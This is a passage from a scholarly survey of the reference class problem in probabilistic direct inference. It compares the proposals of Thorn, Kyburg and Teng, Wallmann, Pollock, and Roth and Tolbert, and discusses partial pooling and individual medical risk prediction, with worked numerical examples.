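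The three answers about Cheesewright now belong to three separate sets of probabilities, and the first no longer has to be an average of the others. This removes the contradiction, but keeping all three answers, which Williamson permits but does not require, has an odd consequence. Suppose Cheesewright is about to take a perfectly reliable test for tuberculosis, and we believe to degree 0.17 that he will develop a cough. After the test we will believe it to degree 0.97 or 0.17. It is odd to stay at 0.17 before the test when we know that the result can raise our probability but cannot lower it. The theory also does not derive the preference for narrower classes from total evidence, since that preference is part of one of its three norms.

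### Thorn's accuracy argument

Thorn argues for preferring narrower classes by comparing the accuracy of policies for assigning probabilities to everyone in a population. A population model has three parts: a set of individuals, the subset that has the property in question, and a division of the whole set into non-overlapping classes, which correspond to the most specific descriptions we can apply. In the doctor's case, the individuals are the thousand patients, the subset is the 600 who recover, and the two classes are patients with and without the marker. A policy may use each patient's class and the frequency of recovery in that class.

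Without restrictions, the best policy would be an oracle that gave probability 1 to every patient who recovers and 0 to everyone else. Thorn therefore compares only "principled" policies, which give the same probability to any two individuals who fit the same most specific description. Giving everyone 0.6 is principled, and so is giving 0.9 to patients with the marker and 0.567 to the rest. Giving 0.9 to some patients with the marker and 0.6 to others with the marker is not principled unless the two groups differ in some describable way, in which case the model should already have separated them.

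He measures accuracy with a proper scoring rule, on which people expect to score best by reporting the probability they actually hold. Let S(q, 1) be the score for assigning probability q to something that happens, and S(q, 0) the score for assigning q to something that does not. The rule is proper if, for all p and q,

p × S(p, 1) + (1 − p) × S(p, 0) ≥ p × S(q, 1) + (1 − p) × S(q, 0).

It is strictly proper if the left side is always greater when p and q differ. The best-known example is squared error, which is the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 for recovery and 0 for no recovery. (Errors are penalties, so the lowest total wins.)

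Theorem 1 says that, within every class, no principled policy has a higher total score than the policy of giving each member the frequency in that class. If the rule is strictly proper, any principled policy that differs from this one does worse in at least one class. The proof is short. Suppose a class has n members, a proportion f of them have the property, and a policy gives them all the probability q. Its total score is

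n × [f × S(q, 1) + (1 − f) × S(q, 0)].

The part in brackets is what someone with a probability of f would expect to score by reporting q. Because the rule is proper, this is highest when q equals f. With squared error, the total error is n × [f(1 − f) + (q − f)²], so a policy pays an extra penalty for any distance between q and f. For the thousand patients, the totals are:

| Total squared error | 0.6 for everyone | 0.9 with the marker, 0.567 without |
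|---|---|---|
| 100 patients with the marker | 18 | 9 |
| 900 patients without it | 222 | 221 |
| All patients | 240 | 230 |

The improvement over all thousand patients is small because only a tenth have the marker, but among those the error is halved. The doctor can follow either policy, and the one that ignores the marker is less accurate. The comparison does not assume that she ought to use the marker. In this respect Thorn's argument resembles Good's, except that it concerns accuracy rather than money.

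Someone might object that a total treats every patient equally, when accuracy about some of them may matter more. Thorn answers that the theorem holds for each class separately. If a principled policy can pick out the patients who matter more, it must use a description that already puts them in one or more classes, and no policy beats the frequency policy within those classes either.

Theorem 2 extends the result to people who cannot always give the most specific description. The doctor may have read the blood test in one file and know only that another file belongs to one of the thousand patients. She may meet the same patient twice, once under each description, without realising it. Over all the patients who fit a description, the best principled policy is to use the frequency for the most specific description she has. This gives 0.9 for the file whose blood test she has read and 0.6 for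 the other, so 0.6 is a mistake only for someone who knows about the marker.

Theorems 3 and 4 are the respective counterparts of Theorems 1 and 2 for people who do not know the frequencies. An expected frequency is the average of a frequency's possible values, weighted by their probabilities. If the doctor cannot remember whether 85 or 95 of the hundred recovered, and thinks the two equally likely, the expected frequency is 0.9. The theorems show that using the expected frequency for the most specific available description gives the highest expected accuracy of any principled policy. As Thorn says, how strongly this supports the policy depends on how good the expectations are. A doctor with badly mistaken expectations would be inaccurate even while following the policy faithfully.

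### Limits of the accuracy argument

The theorems require a known or expected frequency for every relevant class. Someone who has rates for two of Jones's age bands but not for their overlap would first have to estimate the missing rate. Thorn has methods for estimating such rates from wider classes when the data are imprecise, but those methods already assume direct inference and the preference for narrower classes, so they cannot be used to argue for either.

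The theorems also depend on the choice of scoring rule. Linear scoring, which uses the unsquared gap between the probability and the outcome, is not proper. The narrower rates still do better overall than 0.6, with a total error of 460 against 480. But among the patients without the marker, 0.6 has a lower error than 0.567, at 438 against 442. Giving every patient a probability of 1 does better than either policy, with a total error of 400, because a probability of 1 minimizes linear error whenever most members of a class have the property.

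Thorn concedes that linear scoring has some initial appeal. He objects that under improper rules, someone with a perfectly rational probability of 0.9 would expect to be more accurate by believing something else. The argument from averages provides a further reply. A doctor who knows that 90 of the hundred patients recovered, but is certain of each that he recovered, has incoherent beliefs, whatever her score. If she must be coherent and treat the hundred alike, she has to assign each recovery a probability of 0.9 under any scoring rule. The same is true of expected frequencies, since coherent probabilities for the members of a class add up to the number expected to have the property. Thorn's argument therefore depends mostly on the restriction to principled policies.

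That restriction matters even more for a single patient, because the theorems are about totals. If the patient recovers, a probability of 0.9 has a squared error of 0.01 and a probability of 0.6 has a squared error of 0.16. If he does not, the errors are 0.81 and 0.36, so 0.6 was more accurate. Ten of the hundred patients with the marker do not recover, and the theorems do not rule out that this patient is one of them.

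Thorn notes that the results also apply to an individual drawn at random from the population, with each member equally likely to be chosen. For a random draw from the hundred, the expected squared error is 0.09 if the doctor assigns a probability of 0.9 and 0.18 if she assigns 0.6. But a doctor's patients are not usually drawn at random. To apply the calculation to this one, she has to assume that he is as likely to recover as a patient drawn at random from those with the marker, which is the assumption behind every direct inference. If he came to her because an earlier treatment had failed, she has a reason to doubt this, and 0.9 may be too high. If she knows of nothing that sets him apart, she can still insist on 0.6 for him and give the other ninety-nine about 0.903 each. Her probabilities would be coherent and might even turn out to be more accurate, but she could not give a reason for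 choosing him over any of the others.

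## When the narrower class has little data

The patient with the marker belongs to many classes narrower than the hundred who have it. The narrowest contains only him, and its recovery rate is either 0 or 1. If narrower classes always took priority, the doctor would have to use this one, and could say only that the patient's chance of recovery is somewhere from 0 to 1. The same would be true of every individual, so direct inference would never be informative. *Computing Reference Classes* (Loui, 1986) gives the example of a baseball game that the New York Mets are about to play. The narrowest class it belongs to is the class of games identical to it, and anyone who knew how often the Mets win those would already know the result.

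Excluding one-member classes would not solve the problem, because larger classes can also have very little data. Suppose only three patients on record have had some rarer marker, and all three recovered. When a fourth patient with the marker arrives, the doctor has to weigh those three cases against the general recovery rate of 60 per cent. The records of the hundred patients were complete, but these three cases are only a sample, which does not include the new patient.

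### Kyburg and Teng's intervals

Kyburg and Teng (2001) hold in *Evidential Probability* that the probability of an event should reflect both frequencies in the world and everything we know about the event. They express our knowledge of a frequency as an interval, such as "between 40 and 80 per cent". Two intervals conflict if neither contains the other. When the intervals for two nested classes conflict, they use the interval for the narrower class. When one interval contains the other, they use the tighter interval, whichever class it belongs to.

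Suppose the Mets win between 40 and 80 per cent of their home games, and between 10 and 60 per cent of home games with a certain pitcher. These intervals conflict, so we should use the second for a home game with that pitcher. If we knew nothing about the pitcher's games, their interval would run from 0 to 100 per cent. It would contain the first interval, so we should then use the interval for all home games. The one-member class is harmless for the same reason, since an interval from 0 to 100 per cent contains every other interval and can't conflict with any of them.

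The rule also handles an awkward case from Bacchus and colleagues. Suppose we know that between 70 and 80 per cent of birds chirp, and that between 0 and 99 per cent of magpies do. If we always preferred the narrower class, we would have to use the magpie figure for a magpie, even though it is much less informative. Yet if the upper limit for magpies were 100 per cent, we would know nothing about how many of them chirp and would use the figure for birds. Under Kyburg and Teng's rule, we use the figure for birds in both cases.

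Christian Wallmann tests the rule on Roland, a 32-year-old Austrian man. We know that 27.3 per cent of Austrian men smoke. If we also knew that 35.7 per cent of Austrian men his age smoke, we should give him a 0.357 chance of being a smoker. But suppose we know only that the rate at his age is between 20 and 50 per cent. That interval contains 27.3 per cent, so the rule gives 0.273, as if his age made no difference.

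Wallmann objects that small changes in the data can produce large changes in the answer. If the lower limit for 32-year-olds were 28 per cent instead of 27, the intervals would conflict, and the answer would change from exactly 27.3 per cent to a range of 28–50 per cent. In his example with five nested classes, moving one limit by one percentage point changes the answer from 40–80 per cent to 21–22 per cent.

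The doctor would face similar jumps. If she used standard 95 per cent confidence intervals, seven recoveries in seven cases would give an interval from 59 to 100 per cent. This contains the general rate of 60 per cent, so she would use that rate and ignore the seven cases. After an eighth recovery, the interval would start at 63 per cent, and she would have to drop the general rate.

In *Kyburg, Levi, and Petersen*, Stone (1987) gives a counterexample in which a company fills urns with coloured balls. Of the balls the company orders, 51 per cent are red. In its Taiwan division, the proportion is between 1 and 52 per cent. Someone has to guess the colour of a ball from an urn made in Taiwan. The division's interval contains 51 per cent, so the rule gives red a probability of 0.51 and favours guessing red. But almost all the proportions in that interval are below one half, so black seems the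 better guess.

The rule has these problems because it depends only on whether one interval contains another, not on where the true figure is likely to be within an interval. If an interval of 20 to 50 per cent comes from a sample of 32-year-olds, the sample probably had a smoking rate of about 35 per cent, which is some evidence that the rate at Roland's age is above 27.3 per cent.

### Thorn's method of counting subsets

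Thorn takes almost the opposite view. He thinks even slight information about a narrower class defeats an inference from a broader one, unless the narrower class is gerrymandered. This could leave the doctor with only a wide interval, so Thorn adds a way of estimating the frequency in the narrower class from the frequency in the broader one. The estimate is an expected frequency, which, according to his accuracy theorems, people should use when they don't know the frequency itself.

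His example is a soldier called Bill. Company B has 100 soldiers, of whom 25 are non-commissioned officers (NCOs). Bill is one of the ten soldiers in its command unit. We know that either 20 or 30 per cent of the unit are NCOs, but not which. Thorn treats the unit itself as an individual and looks for a reference class for it. He chooses all the groups of ten that someone could form from the company's soldiers with either two or three NCOs. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, the numbers of groups are:

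Two NCOs: C(25, 2) × C(75, 8) ≈ 5.06 trillion

Three NCOs: C(25, 3) × C(75, 7) ≈ 4.57 trillion

About 52.6 per cent of these groups have two NCOs and 47.4 per cent have three. By direct inference, those are the probabilities that the command unit has two or three. The expected frequency is therefore

0.2 × 0.526 + 0.3 × 0.474 ≈ 0.247,

and this is the probability that Bill is an NCO. (Thorn's published answer is 0.2485, because he gives the two shares as 51.5 and 48.5 per cent, a small slip in the arithmetic.)

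If we knew nothing about the unit, we would have to consider every group of ten. Their average proportion of NCOs is exactly 25 per cent, the same as in the company. This is true for groups of any size, even groups of one, since 25 of the 100 soldiers are NCOs. The expected frequency in the class that contains only Bill is therefore 0.25. This solves the problem of the one-member class. The narrowest class can keep its priority because, without special information about it, its expected frequency is the one we already had from the wider class.

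The method also does better than Kyburg and Teng's rule in some cases like Stone's. Suppose that half the members of a class of 1,000 have a property, and that at most half the members of a subclass of 100 do. Kyburg and Teng's rule gives a member of the subclass a probability of 0.5. Thorn's method gives about 0.465, though its answer approaches 0.5 as the classes grow.

### Wallmann's objections and his alternative

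Wallmann changes the higher of the two possible rates in Bill's unit and leaves everything else as it was:

| Possible share of NCOs in the unit | Expected frequency |
|---|---|
| 20% or 30% | 0.247 |
| 20% or 40% | 0.267 |
| 20% or 50% | 0.246 |
| 20% or 60% | 0.216 |
| 20% or 70% | 0.203 |

Beyond a certain point, the higher the second rate is, the less likely Bill is to be an NCO, because very few groups of ten from the company have a high proportion of NCOs. Groups with two NCOs are about 156 times as common as groups with seven, so a rate of 70 per cent gets almost no weight.

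These answers would be right for ten soldiers picked by lot, but armies don't form command units that way. In Thorn's own story, we are unsure of the rate because it differs between artillery and infantry companies, and we don't know which kind Company B is. The obvious way to weigh the two rates is then to find out how many companies there are of each kind. The number of groups that someone could form from the company's soldiers is barely relevant.

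The problem gets worse as the classes grow. In a class of 1,000 in which a quarter have some property, 95 per cent of the subsets with 100 members have a rate between 17 and 33 per cent. If we know only that the rate in one such subset is between 20 and 40 per cent, Thorn's method gives 0.257. Raising the upper limit to 100 per cent does not change the answer. There are tens of thousands of 32-year-old Austrian men, so almost every subset of the wider class that is this large has a smoking rate very close to 27.3 per cent. The method therefore puts the probability that Roland smokes at about 0.273, as Kyburg and Teng's rule does.

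Wallmann thinks the mistake is to treat the classes we use as arbitrary subsets. We consider age when we estimate someone's chance of smoking because we expect it to matter. In the United States, smoking rates differ greatly by sex, age, education and income, and such differences would be almost impossible if these groups were random selections from the population. He proposes replacing Thorn's count with a "natural distribution", which describes how much frequencies vary among the subclasses that people actually use in direct inference.

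The natural distribution then serves as a Bayesian prior, which one updates on a sample from the narrower class. The sample favours some frequencies over others, even among those inside an interval or among those outside it. For instance, finding a property in 8 of 16 sampled members is about 3,500 times as probable if the true rate is 50 per cent as if it is 10 per cent. The probability that an individual has the property is the expected frequency after this update.

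If we used Thorn's subsets as the prior, a sample would have almost no effect. Suppose 10,000 people have a marker, and a doctor has followed 100 of them, of whom 90 recovered. If the 10,000 were a random selection from a much larger population with a 60 per cent recovery rate, we would still expect 60 per cent of the other 9,900 to recover, which makes the expected rate for all 10,000 only 60.3 per cent. The random-worlds method also cannot learn from a sample.

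Thorn concedes that his first method goes wrong for sampled data, and credits Wallmann with the point. He has since proposed a second method that combines a sample with the rate in the broader class. In his example, 20 per cent of ten million Bavarian voters chose the Social Democrats, and 100,000 of them were from Nuremberg. If 40 per cent of a sample of 1,000 Nuremberg voters chose the party, the expected rate in the city is between 38.6 and 39.9 per cent. With the same share in a sample of 100, it is between 35.7 and 39.4 per cent. He still defends the first method where the limits on a frequency come from a full count instead of a sample.

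Wallmann's diagnosis seems right, but he leaves most of the work undone. He suggests estimating the natural distribution by collecting examples of direct inference and recording how subclass rates differ from those in the wider classes. Such a collection would mix smoking rates with baseball results, and it might exaggerate the differences, because people are more likely to publish a subclass's rate when it is unusual. For Roland, the smoking rates of Austrian men of other ages would be a better guide.

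### Partial pooling

Statisticians commonly do something like this. In partial pooling, they estimate the rates in many related groups together, and pull the estimate for each group towards the overall rate. As Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) explain in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, the pull is stronger for groups with less data. In a simple version, the estimate is

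(k × m + s) / (k + n),

where m is the overall rate, n is the number of cases in the narrower class, and s is the number of those that had the outcome. The number k says how many cases the prior is worth. Suppose the doctor's prior is worth 20 cases and has its centre at 0.6. It then has the same effect as 12 recoveries among 20 earlier patients. Three recoveries in three cases give (12 + 3)/23, or about 0.65, while 90 in 100 give (12 + 90)/120, or 0.85. There are no sudden jumps, either. Seven recoveries in seven cases give 0.70, and eight in eight give 0.71.

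The value of k depends on how much the groups differ. If v is the variance of their rates (the average squared distance from m), then for the usual kind of prior, a beta distribution,

k = m(1 − m)/v − 1.

A prior worth 20 cases fits groups whose recovery rates typically differ from 60 per cent by about 11 percentage points. With other amounts of variation, the same data give different answers:

| Typical difference from 60% | Prior worth | 3 of 3 recover | 90 of 100 recover |
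|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 95 cases | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| 11 points | 20 cases | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| 20 points | 5 cases | 0.75 | 0.89 |

Roland can now get an estimate that takes account of his age. A sample of 40 men with 14 smokers would, on its own, give an interval of roughly 20 to 50 per cent. Suppose that smoking rates at different ages typically differ from 27.3 per cent by about eight points, which gives the prior the same weight as 30 cases. His chance of being a smoker is then (30 × 0.273 + 14)/70, or about 0.32.

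Partial pooling works by trading one kind of error for another. A rate calculated from three cases has no bias, meaning that it would be right on average if someone could repeat the sampling many times. But it has high variance, because it changes a great deal from one sample to the next. The overall rate is stable, but it is biased for any group that differs from the rest. Bi and colleagues put the choice in these terms: too much pooling biases an estimate, and too little makes it unstable. If group rates typically differ from 60 per cent by 11 points, the typical errors (the square roots of the average squared errors) are:

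| Estimate | With 3 cases | With 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rate of 60% | 10.7 points | 10.7 points |
| The group's own rate | 27.6 points | 4.8 points |
| Partial pooling | 10.0 points | 4.4 points |

With three cases, even ignoring the narrower class is far better than relying on it alone, but with 100 the reverse is true. In both columns, partial pooling does slightly better than the better of these two methods.

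These are averages over many groups, and partial pooling can do badly for a group that is exceptional. If 90 per cent of patients with the rarer marker recover in the long run, an estimate from three cases alone has a typical error of 17 points, compared with 26 for the pooled estimate. The doctor can't tell from three cases whether the group is exceptional. Three recoveries out of three wouldn't be surprising even if the marker were irrelevant, since the probability would be 0.6³, or about 0.22. Someone who checked a hundred irrelevant markers, each with three patients, would expect to find about 22 for which every patient recovered. *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026) uses pooling partly for this reason. The usual corrections for multiple comparisons raise the standard of evidence for declaring a difference real, but they leave the exaggerated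 estimate unchanged.

A doctor who answers 0.65 is still following the preference for narrower classes, even though most of the weight comes from patients without the marker. Her answer is an estimate of the recovery rate among patients who have the marker, and she uses the other patients as evidence about that rate. Their influence shrinks towards zero as more patients with the marker come in. Partial pooling therefore keeps the preference and drops only the assumption that evidence about a class has to come from its own members. The same is true of Thorn's and Wallmann's methods. Kyburg and Teng, however, abandon the preference when intervals don't conflict, because they then use the broader rate without asking whether it is a good estimate of the narrower one.

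Pooling also replaces Reichenbach's unspecified threshold for reliability with a gradual change in weight. The statistical criteria that Cheng recommended to courts still require a choice between giving a class its own rate and leaving it out. But pooling requires someone to estimate how much groups of this kind usually differ, which means choosing a collection of groups to compare. This is easy when the doctor has rates for hundreds of other markers, but for an unfamiliar kind of marker, k is partly a guess. The table shows that with three cases, the choice of k can change the answer from 0.61 to 0.75.

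### Predictions for individual patients

Medical researchers face the choice between narrow and broad classes when they build a model for one patient from the records of similar patients. Krikella and Dubin (2026), in *A General Mixture Loss Function to Optimize a Personalized Predictive Model*, studied how many similar patients to include. They simulated 10,000 patients with 40 features and 12 ways the features might produce an outcome. Models that used fewer, more similar patients were generally better at distinguishing those who would have the outcome from those who would not, while models that used more of the data tended to be better calibrated. As a compromise, they advise searching for the best group size between 20 and 70 per cent of the available patients, much larger groups than a strict preference for the narrowest class would suggest.

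Larger samples reduce only part of the uncertainty about one person. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) used 59,400 models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour was malignant for the same 100 patients. They first kept the method fixed and changed only the random sample of patients used to train the model. With samples of 400, the middle 95 per cent of the estimates for a single patient spanned 0.22 on average. With samples of 10,000, the span fell to 0.04.

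They also varied the type of model, the methods of measuring tumours and handling missing data, and the hospital that supplied the training data (Leuven, Rome or Malmö). Even with 10,000 training patients, the average range was 0.39, and for one patient it was 0.99. For the average patient, 11 per cent of the models put the risk on the opposite side of the 10 per cent threshold for surgery from most models, only slightly fewer than the 12 per cent with samples of 400.

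The large training sets were synthetic, and the ranges give equal weight to all the methods, though a careful researcher might prefer some to others. But on average the models performed well across the 100 patients. When one patient had a malignant tumour and another did not, the models gave the first a higher risk about 92 per cent of the time. Barreñada and colleagues connect the result to the reference class problem, because recording other features would put a patient in a different class. All their models started from the same six features, so the study probably understates how much the estimates for one patient can differ. Partial pooling can make an estimate for a class with few members more stable, but a doctor still has to choose which class and hospital the estimate should describe.

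## When two classes overlap and neither is narrower

A doctor who pools her data can estimate the recovery rate in a narrow class from a handful of its members. Sometimes she has no data on that class, only statistics on two wider classes that overlap there. The standard example comes from *On Interacting Defaults* by Reiter and Criscuolo (1981). Quakers are typically pacifists and Republicans typically are not, and the problem is to decide whether Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican, was a pacifist.

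Neither class contains the other, so the principle of specificity does not apply. As with Tweety the penguin, default logic produces two extensions, but this time neither is plainly wrong. A cautious reasoner accepts only what both extensions contain, and so takes no view about Nixon.

Figures alone do not help, any more than they did for the English consumptives in Madeira. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 Quakers are pacifists, that 400 of 1,000 Republicans are, and that 50 people are both Quakers and Republicans. Each row of this table fits those figures:

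| Pacifists among the 50 who are both | Among the other 950 Quakers | Among the other 950 Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 400 |
| 25 | 575 | 375 |
| 50 | 550 | 350 |

The full range of rates remains possible for any overlap of up to 400 people, but a larger overlap narrows it. If 600 people were both, between a third and two thirds of them would have to be pacifists. At 800, the largest overlap these figures allow, exactly half would have to be.

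### No answer, or a range

Reichenbach thought that the only remedy was to collect statistics on the overlap, and Thorn describes this as the common view ever since. This is good advice when there is time to collect them, but a doctor may have to treat a patient today. Bacchus and colleagues object that we assign probabilities because we have to act when our knowledge does not settle a question. In their example, Fred has high cholesterol, and 15 per cent of people with high cholesterol get heart disease. We then learn that he is also a heavy smoker, and that 9 per cent of heavy smokers get it. It would be strange if this extra information left us with no opinion about Fred's risk when we had one before.

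Kyburg and Teng, whose rule for nested classes compares intervals, also use an interval here, the shortest one that covers both figures. This puts Nixon's probability of being a pacifist between 0.4 and 0.6. The rate in the overlap may still lie well outside that interval, as the table shows.

Pollock gives a case in which the probability probably lies outside the interval between the two classes' statistics. Bernard has symptoms that give him a 0.6 chance of having a certain disease. Among people with his symptoms, 70 per cent of those who test positive on one test have the disease, and so do 75 per cent of those who test positive on another. Bernard tests positive on both. The two statistics give an interval of 0.7 to 0.75, but two positive results should normally be stronger evidence than one, which would put his chance above 0.75.

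### Pollock's estimate

Pollock had once accepted that conflicting inferences of this kind simply defeat each other. He later found a formula for the rate one should expect in the overlap. If r and s are the rates in the two classes, and a is the overall rate in a background class that contains both, the expected rate is

Y(r, s : a) = rs(1 − a) / (a(1 − r − s) + rs).

Take the patient who has the marker and is also over seventy. The recovery rates are 0.9 with the marker, 0.4 over seventy and 0.6 overall, so the formula gives

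(0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4) / (0.6 × (1 − 0.9 − 0.4) + 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.144 / 0.18 = 0.8.

The formula assumes that the two features are independent among patients who recover, and also among those who do not, as a count of patients shows. Suppose that 200 of the thousand patients are over seventy, of whom 80 recover. Among the 600 patients who recover, 90 have the marker and 80 are over seventy. If age and the marker are independent within this group, 80 × 90/600, or 12, patients have both features. Among the 400 who do not recover, 10 have the marker and 120 are over seventy, so on the same assumption 3 have both. That makes 15 patients in the overlap, 12 of whom recover.

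Pollock defends such assumptions by counting possibilities. Of all the subsets of ten million objects, 99 per cent have a size within 0.08 per cent of five million, because there are far more ways to choose about half the objects than to choose many more or many fewer. Similarly, when the population is very large, nearly all the pairs of classes that fit the known rates have a rate close to Y in their overlap. By the statistical syllogism, we may then expect Y unless we learn of something that makes this case different, such as a causal connection between the two features.

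For Bernard, the formula gives about 0.82, which is above the interval, as it should be if the tests are independent in the required sense. (Pollock's published answer is 0.875, which is the result for an overall rate of 0.5, not 0.6.) But if both tests detect the same antibody, nearly everyone who is positive on one will be positive on the other. The second result then adds almost nothing, and Bernard's chance should stay close to 0.7 or 0.75.

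Pollock's counting can't distinguish these situations, because it treats the classes as arbitrary selections from the population. Wallmann found the same fault in Thorn's method for the army unit. Thorn objects that Pollock's argument makes us far too confident, because with a large enough population we would have to be virtually certain that the rate in the overlap is almost exactly Y. It seems better to treat Y as a starting point for someone who has looked for a connection between the features and found none.

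Thorn also asks which population should supply the overall rate, and takes it to be the class of all objects. Suppose that half the members of each of two classes have some property, such as owning a gun, but only 1 per cent of all objects do. The formula then gives 0.99 for the overlap, which is absurd. Pollock's rules suggest a reply. When he knows that two classes lie within some narrower class, he stops assuming that they are independent in the wider one. Only people own guns, and the two classes are presumably classes of people, so the overall rate should be the rate among people, or in some narrower class that contains both. The preference for narrower classes therefore also helps to choose the overall rate.

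### Thorn's pairs

Thorn looks for another class that counts as narrower than both of the original ones and whose rate he can calculate, instead of estimating the rate in the overlap. In his example, Robert lives in a south-facing flat, and 60 per cent of residents of such flats own a car. He also lives on the third floor, where 40 per cent of residents own one. Thorn takes every pair made up of a south-facing resident and a third-floor resident, and keeps only those in which both people own a car or neither does. Robert paired with himself is one of these pairs.

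If there are 100 residents of each kind, there are 60 × 40, or 2,400, pairs in which both own a car and 40 × 60, also 2,400, in which neither does. Half the pairs are car owners, so Thorn gives Robert a 0.5 chance of owning a car. He argues that this inference takes priority under the ordinary rule, because belonging to such a pair requires everything that belonging to either class does, and more. In general, his answer is

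rs / (rs + (1 − r)(1 − s)).

This is what Pollock's formula gives when the overall rate is 0.5. Bacchus and colleagues derive the same expression from their random-worlds method for classes that hardly overlap, and apply it to Nixon. If 80 per cent of Quakers and 80 per cent of Republicans were pacifists, his probability of being one would be about 0.94. If the two rates are defaults, meaning one is close to 1 and the other close to 0, the method gives no definite answer, because the result depends on which default has fewer exceptions. It is 0.5 only if the defaults are equally strong.

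A referee pointed out a difficulty with the pairs. Suppose the rates are 0.75 and 0.25, so that pairs give 0.5. We could also form triples, with one person from the first class and two from the second, and keep those in which all three match. These triples form a narrower class than the pairs by Thorn's criterion, but they count the second class twice and give 0.25. Thorn can construct an even narrower class of triples that restores 0.5, but someone else can then respond with groups of four. Thorn prevents this from continuing indefinitely by limiting the size of the groups.

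Thorn admits that he has no direct argument for a limit, but he notes that even simple inferences would fail without one. If 60 per cent of a class have some property, then among pairs whose members either both have it or both lack it, 9 in 13, or about 69 per cent, have it. This seems to count against using such pairs, because keeping only the pairs that match exaggerates whichever outcome is more common, although we have learned nothing new about the individual.

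The main objection is that Thorn's formula ignores the overall rate, and so treats any rate below one half as evidence against the outcome. It gives Fred less than a 2 per cent chance of heart disease, far below the rate for people with high cholesterol or for heavy smokers. If 5 per cent of people in general get heart disease, both facts about Fred are bad news, and Pollock's formula gives him a 25 per cent chance. Pollock makes the same point with two tests for a rare disease. (When the overall rate is unknown, he estimates it from the other two rates instead of assuming 0.5.)

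| | Rates in the two classes | Overall rate | Interval | Thorn | Pollock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient recovers | 0.9, 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4–0.9 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Bernard has the disease | 0.7, 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.7–0.75 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Fred gets heart disease | 0.15, 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.09–0.15 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Alfred paid | 0.9, 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.67–0.9 | 0.95 | 0.999 |

Thorn accepts that the overall rate can matter, but in his example it fixes the rate in the overlap exactly, and he replies that the problem then does not arise. That reply doesn't cover Fred's case, where the overall rate is relevant but not decisive. Thorn also argues that his class of pairs is narrower than the class Pollock reasons from, so Pollock should prefer it. If so, a formal test of narrowness can select an answer that leaves out relevant evidence, which the requirement of total evidence forbids.

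*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* presents Alfred's case, the philosopher Renée Jorgensen Bolinger's variant of Cohen's rodeo, as one with no data on the class that matters. Only ten of the thousand spectators paid. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians, and Alfred is the only person who is both. But these figures show that Alfred paid. If he had not, the nine Scouts and two Canadians who did would be eleven different people, and only ten people paid. The interval excludes the correct answer, and Pollock's formula comes closest to it. Totals are seldom this informative, but it is a mistake to ignore them.

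### Testing two models where they disagree

Roth and Tolbert think statistics cannot solve the problem for a single individual, but they argue that the problem becomes more manageable when someone makes predictions about many people. Suppose a hospital uses a statistical model to predict which patients will need to return within twelve weeks, and sends nurses to visit those at highest risk. Another model might fit the records equally well and match the actual return rate in every group that anyone has checked, yet assign the highest risks to different patients, in which case the choice of who gets a visit would seem arbitrary.

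Their solution is to treat the patients about whom the models disagree as a reference class. Someone first chooses a tolerance e, such as 0.05, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Find everyone for whom the two predictions differ by more than e. If they make up less than a proportion e of the population, stop.
2. Separate the people to whom the first model gives the higher probability from those to whom the second does, and take the larger group.
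3. Use new data to estimate the actual rate in that group. If a model's average prediction for the group is wrong by more than e/2, raise or lower its predictions there to correct the average.
4. Return to step 1.

Within the chosen group, one model's predictions are always higher than the other's by more than e. Their averages therefore differ by more than e, so at least one average is more than e/2 away from the actual rate. Without the separation in step 2, positive and negative differences between the models could cancel out, leaving the averages close even though the individual predictions disagree.

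Each correction lowers a model's average squared error by at least about e³/8, because the group contains at least a proportion e/2 of the population and the correction exceeds e/2. Since the error cannot fall below zero, the process must end. With high probability, the final models differ by more than e for at most a proportion e of people, and neither is less accurate than it was at the start.

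The amount of data required depends on the tolerance and the desired confidence, but not on how many features the models use. For models with an average squared error of at most 0.1, a tolerance of 0.05 and 95 per cent confidence, Roth and Tolbert arrive at 800 rounds and 34,000 records. These figures leave out constant factors, so the real requirement could be several times larger.

To apply the procedure to the patient who has the marker and is over seventy, suppose that a large population has the same proportions as the thousand patients and that 80 per cent of those in the overlap recover. One model uses only the marker, so it gives people in the overlap a 0.9 chance of recovery. The other uses only age and gives them 0.4. With a tolerance of 0.05, the procedure ends after two rounds of corrections. The models then agree to within 0.05 about everyone except the patients in the overlap.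 One model gives those patients a 0.77 chance of recovery and the other gives them 0.48. This disagreement is consistent with the guarantee because these patients are only 1.5 per cent of the population.

A tolerance of 0.01 would force the procedure to examine these patients, but by Roth and Tolbert's formula it would need about 280 times as many records. Someone who cared about these patients in particular could collect data on them, as Reichenbach advised. The procedure's advantage is that it finds the larger groups for which such data are needed, even if nobody had thought of them as classes.

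Models can also agree and still be wrong. Two models that give every patient a 0.6 chance of recovery never disagree, so comparing them would not reveal that the marker matters. Roth and Tolbert's method can correct a model on any group that someone lists in advance and that is large enough to measure, but someone has to think of listing the patients with the marker. The corrections must also use data from the population that the predictions are about. To reconcile the ovarian tumour models that Barreñada and colleagues compared, for example, someone would first have to decide which hospital's patients to test the models on.

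### Whether neural networks avoid the problem

The philosopher Oliver Buchholz had made a bolder claim in 2023, that deep neural networks overcome some instances of the reference class problem. These networks learn to predict by adjusting a very large number of numerical weights. Traditional statistics has to trade narrowness against reliability, but some large networks fit their training data perfectly and still predict new cases well. On Buchholz's account, they start from a very narrow description, such as every pixel of an image, and training reduces the weight of features that do not help. The resulting class would be narrow, backed by plenty of data, and homogeneous in roughly Salmon's sense.

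Roth and Tolbert reject this, because different networks that are equally accurate overall often disagree about individuals. If training led each network to the right class for a person, the networks should give that person the same probability. Buchholz could reply that he promised only a well-justified class that yields accurate predictions, not a provably correct one. But the original problem was that two well-justified classes can support different probabilities for the same person.

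His claim is most convincing for his main example, the classification of images. The pixels usually determine whether a picture shows a dog, so good networks will give nearly all pictures a probability close to 0 or 1, and their probabilities will rarely differ much. But a patient's records seldom determine whether the patient will recover, so two networks could each predict the right number of recoveries among thousands of patients and still give quite different chances to the patient who has the marker and is over seventy.

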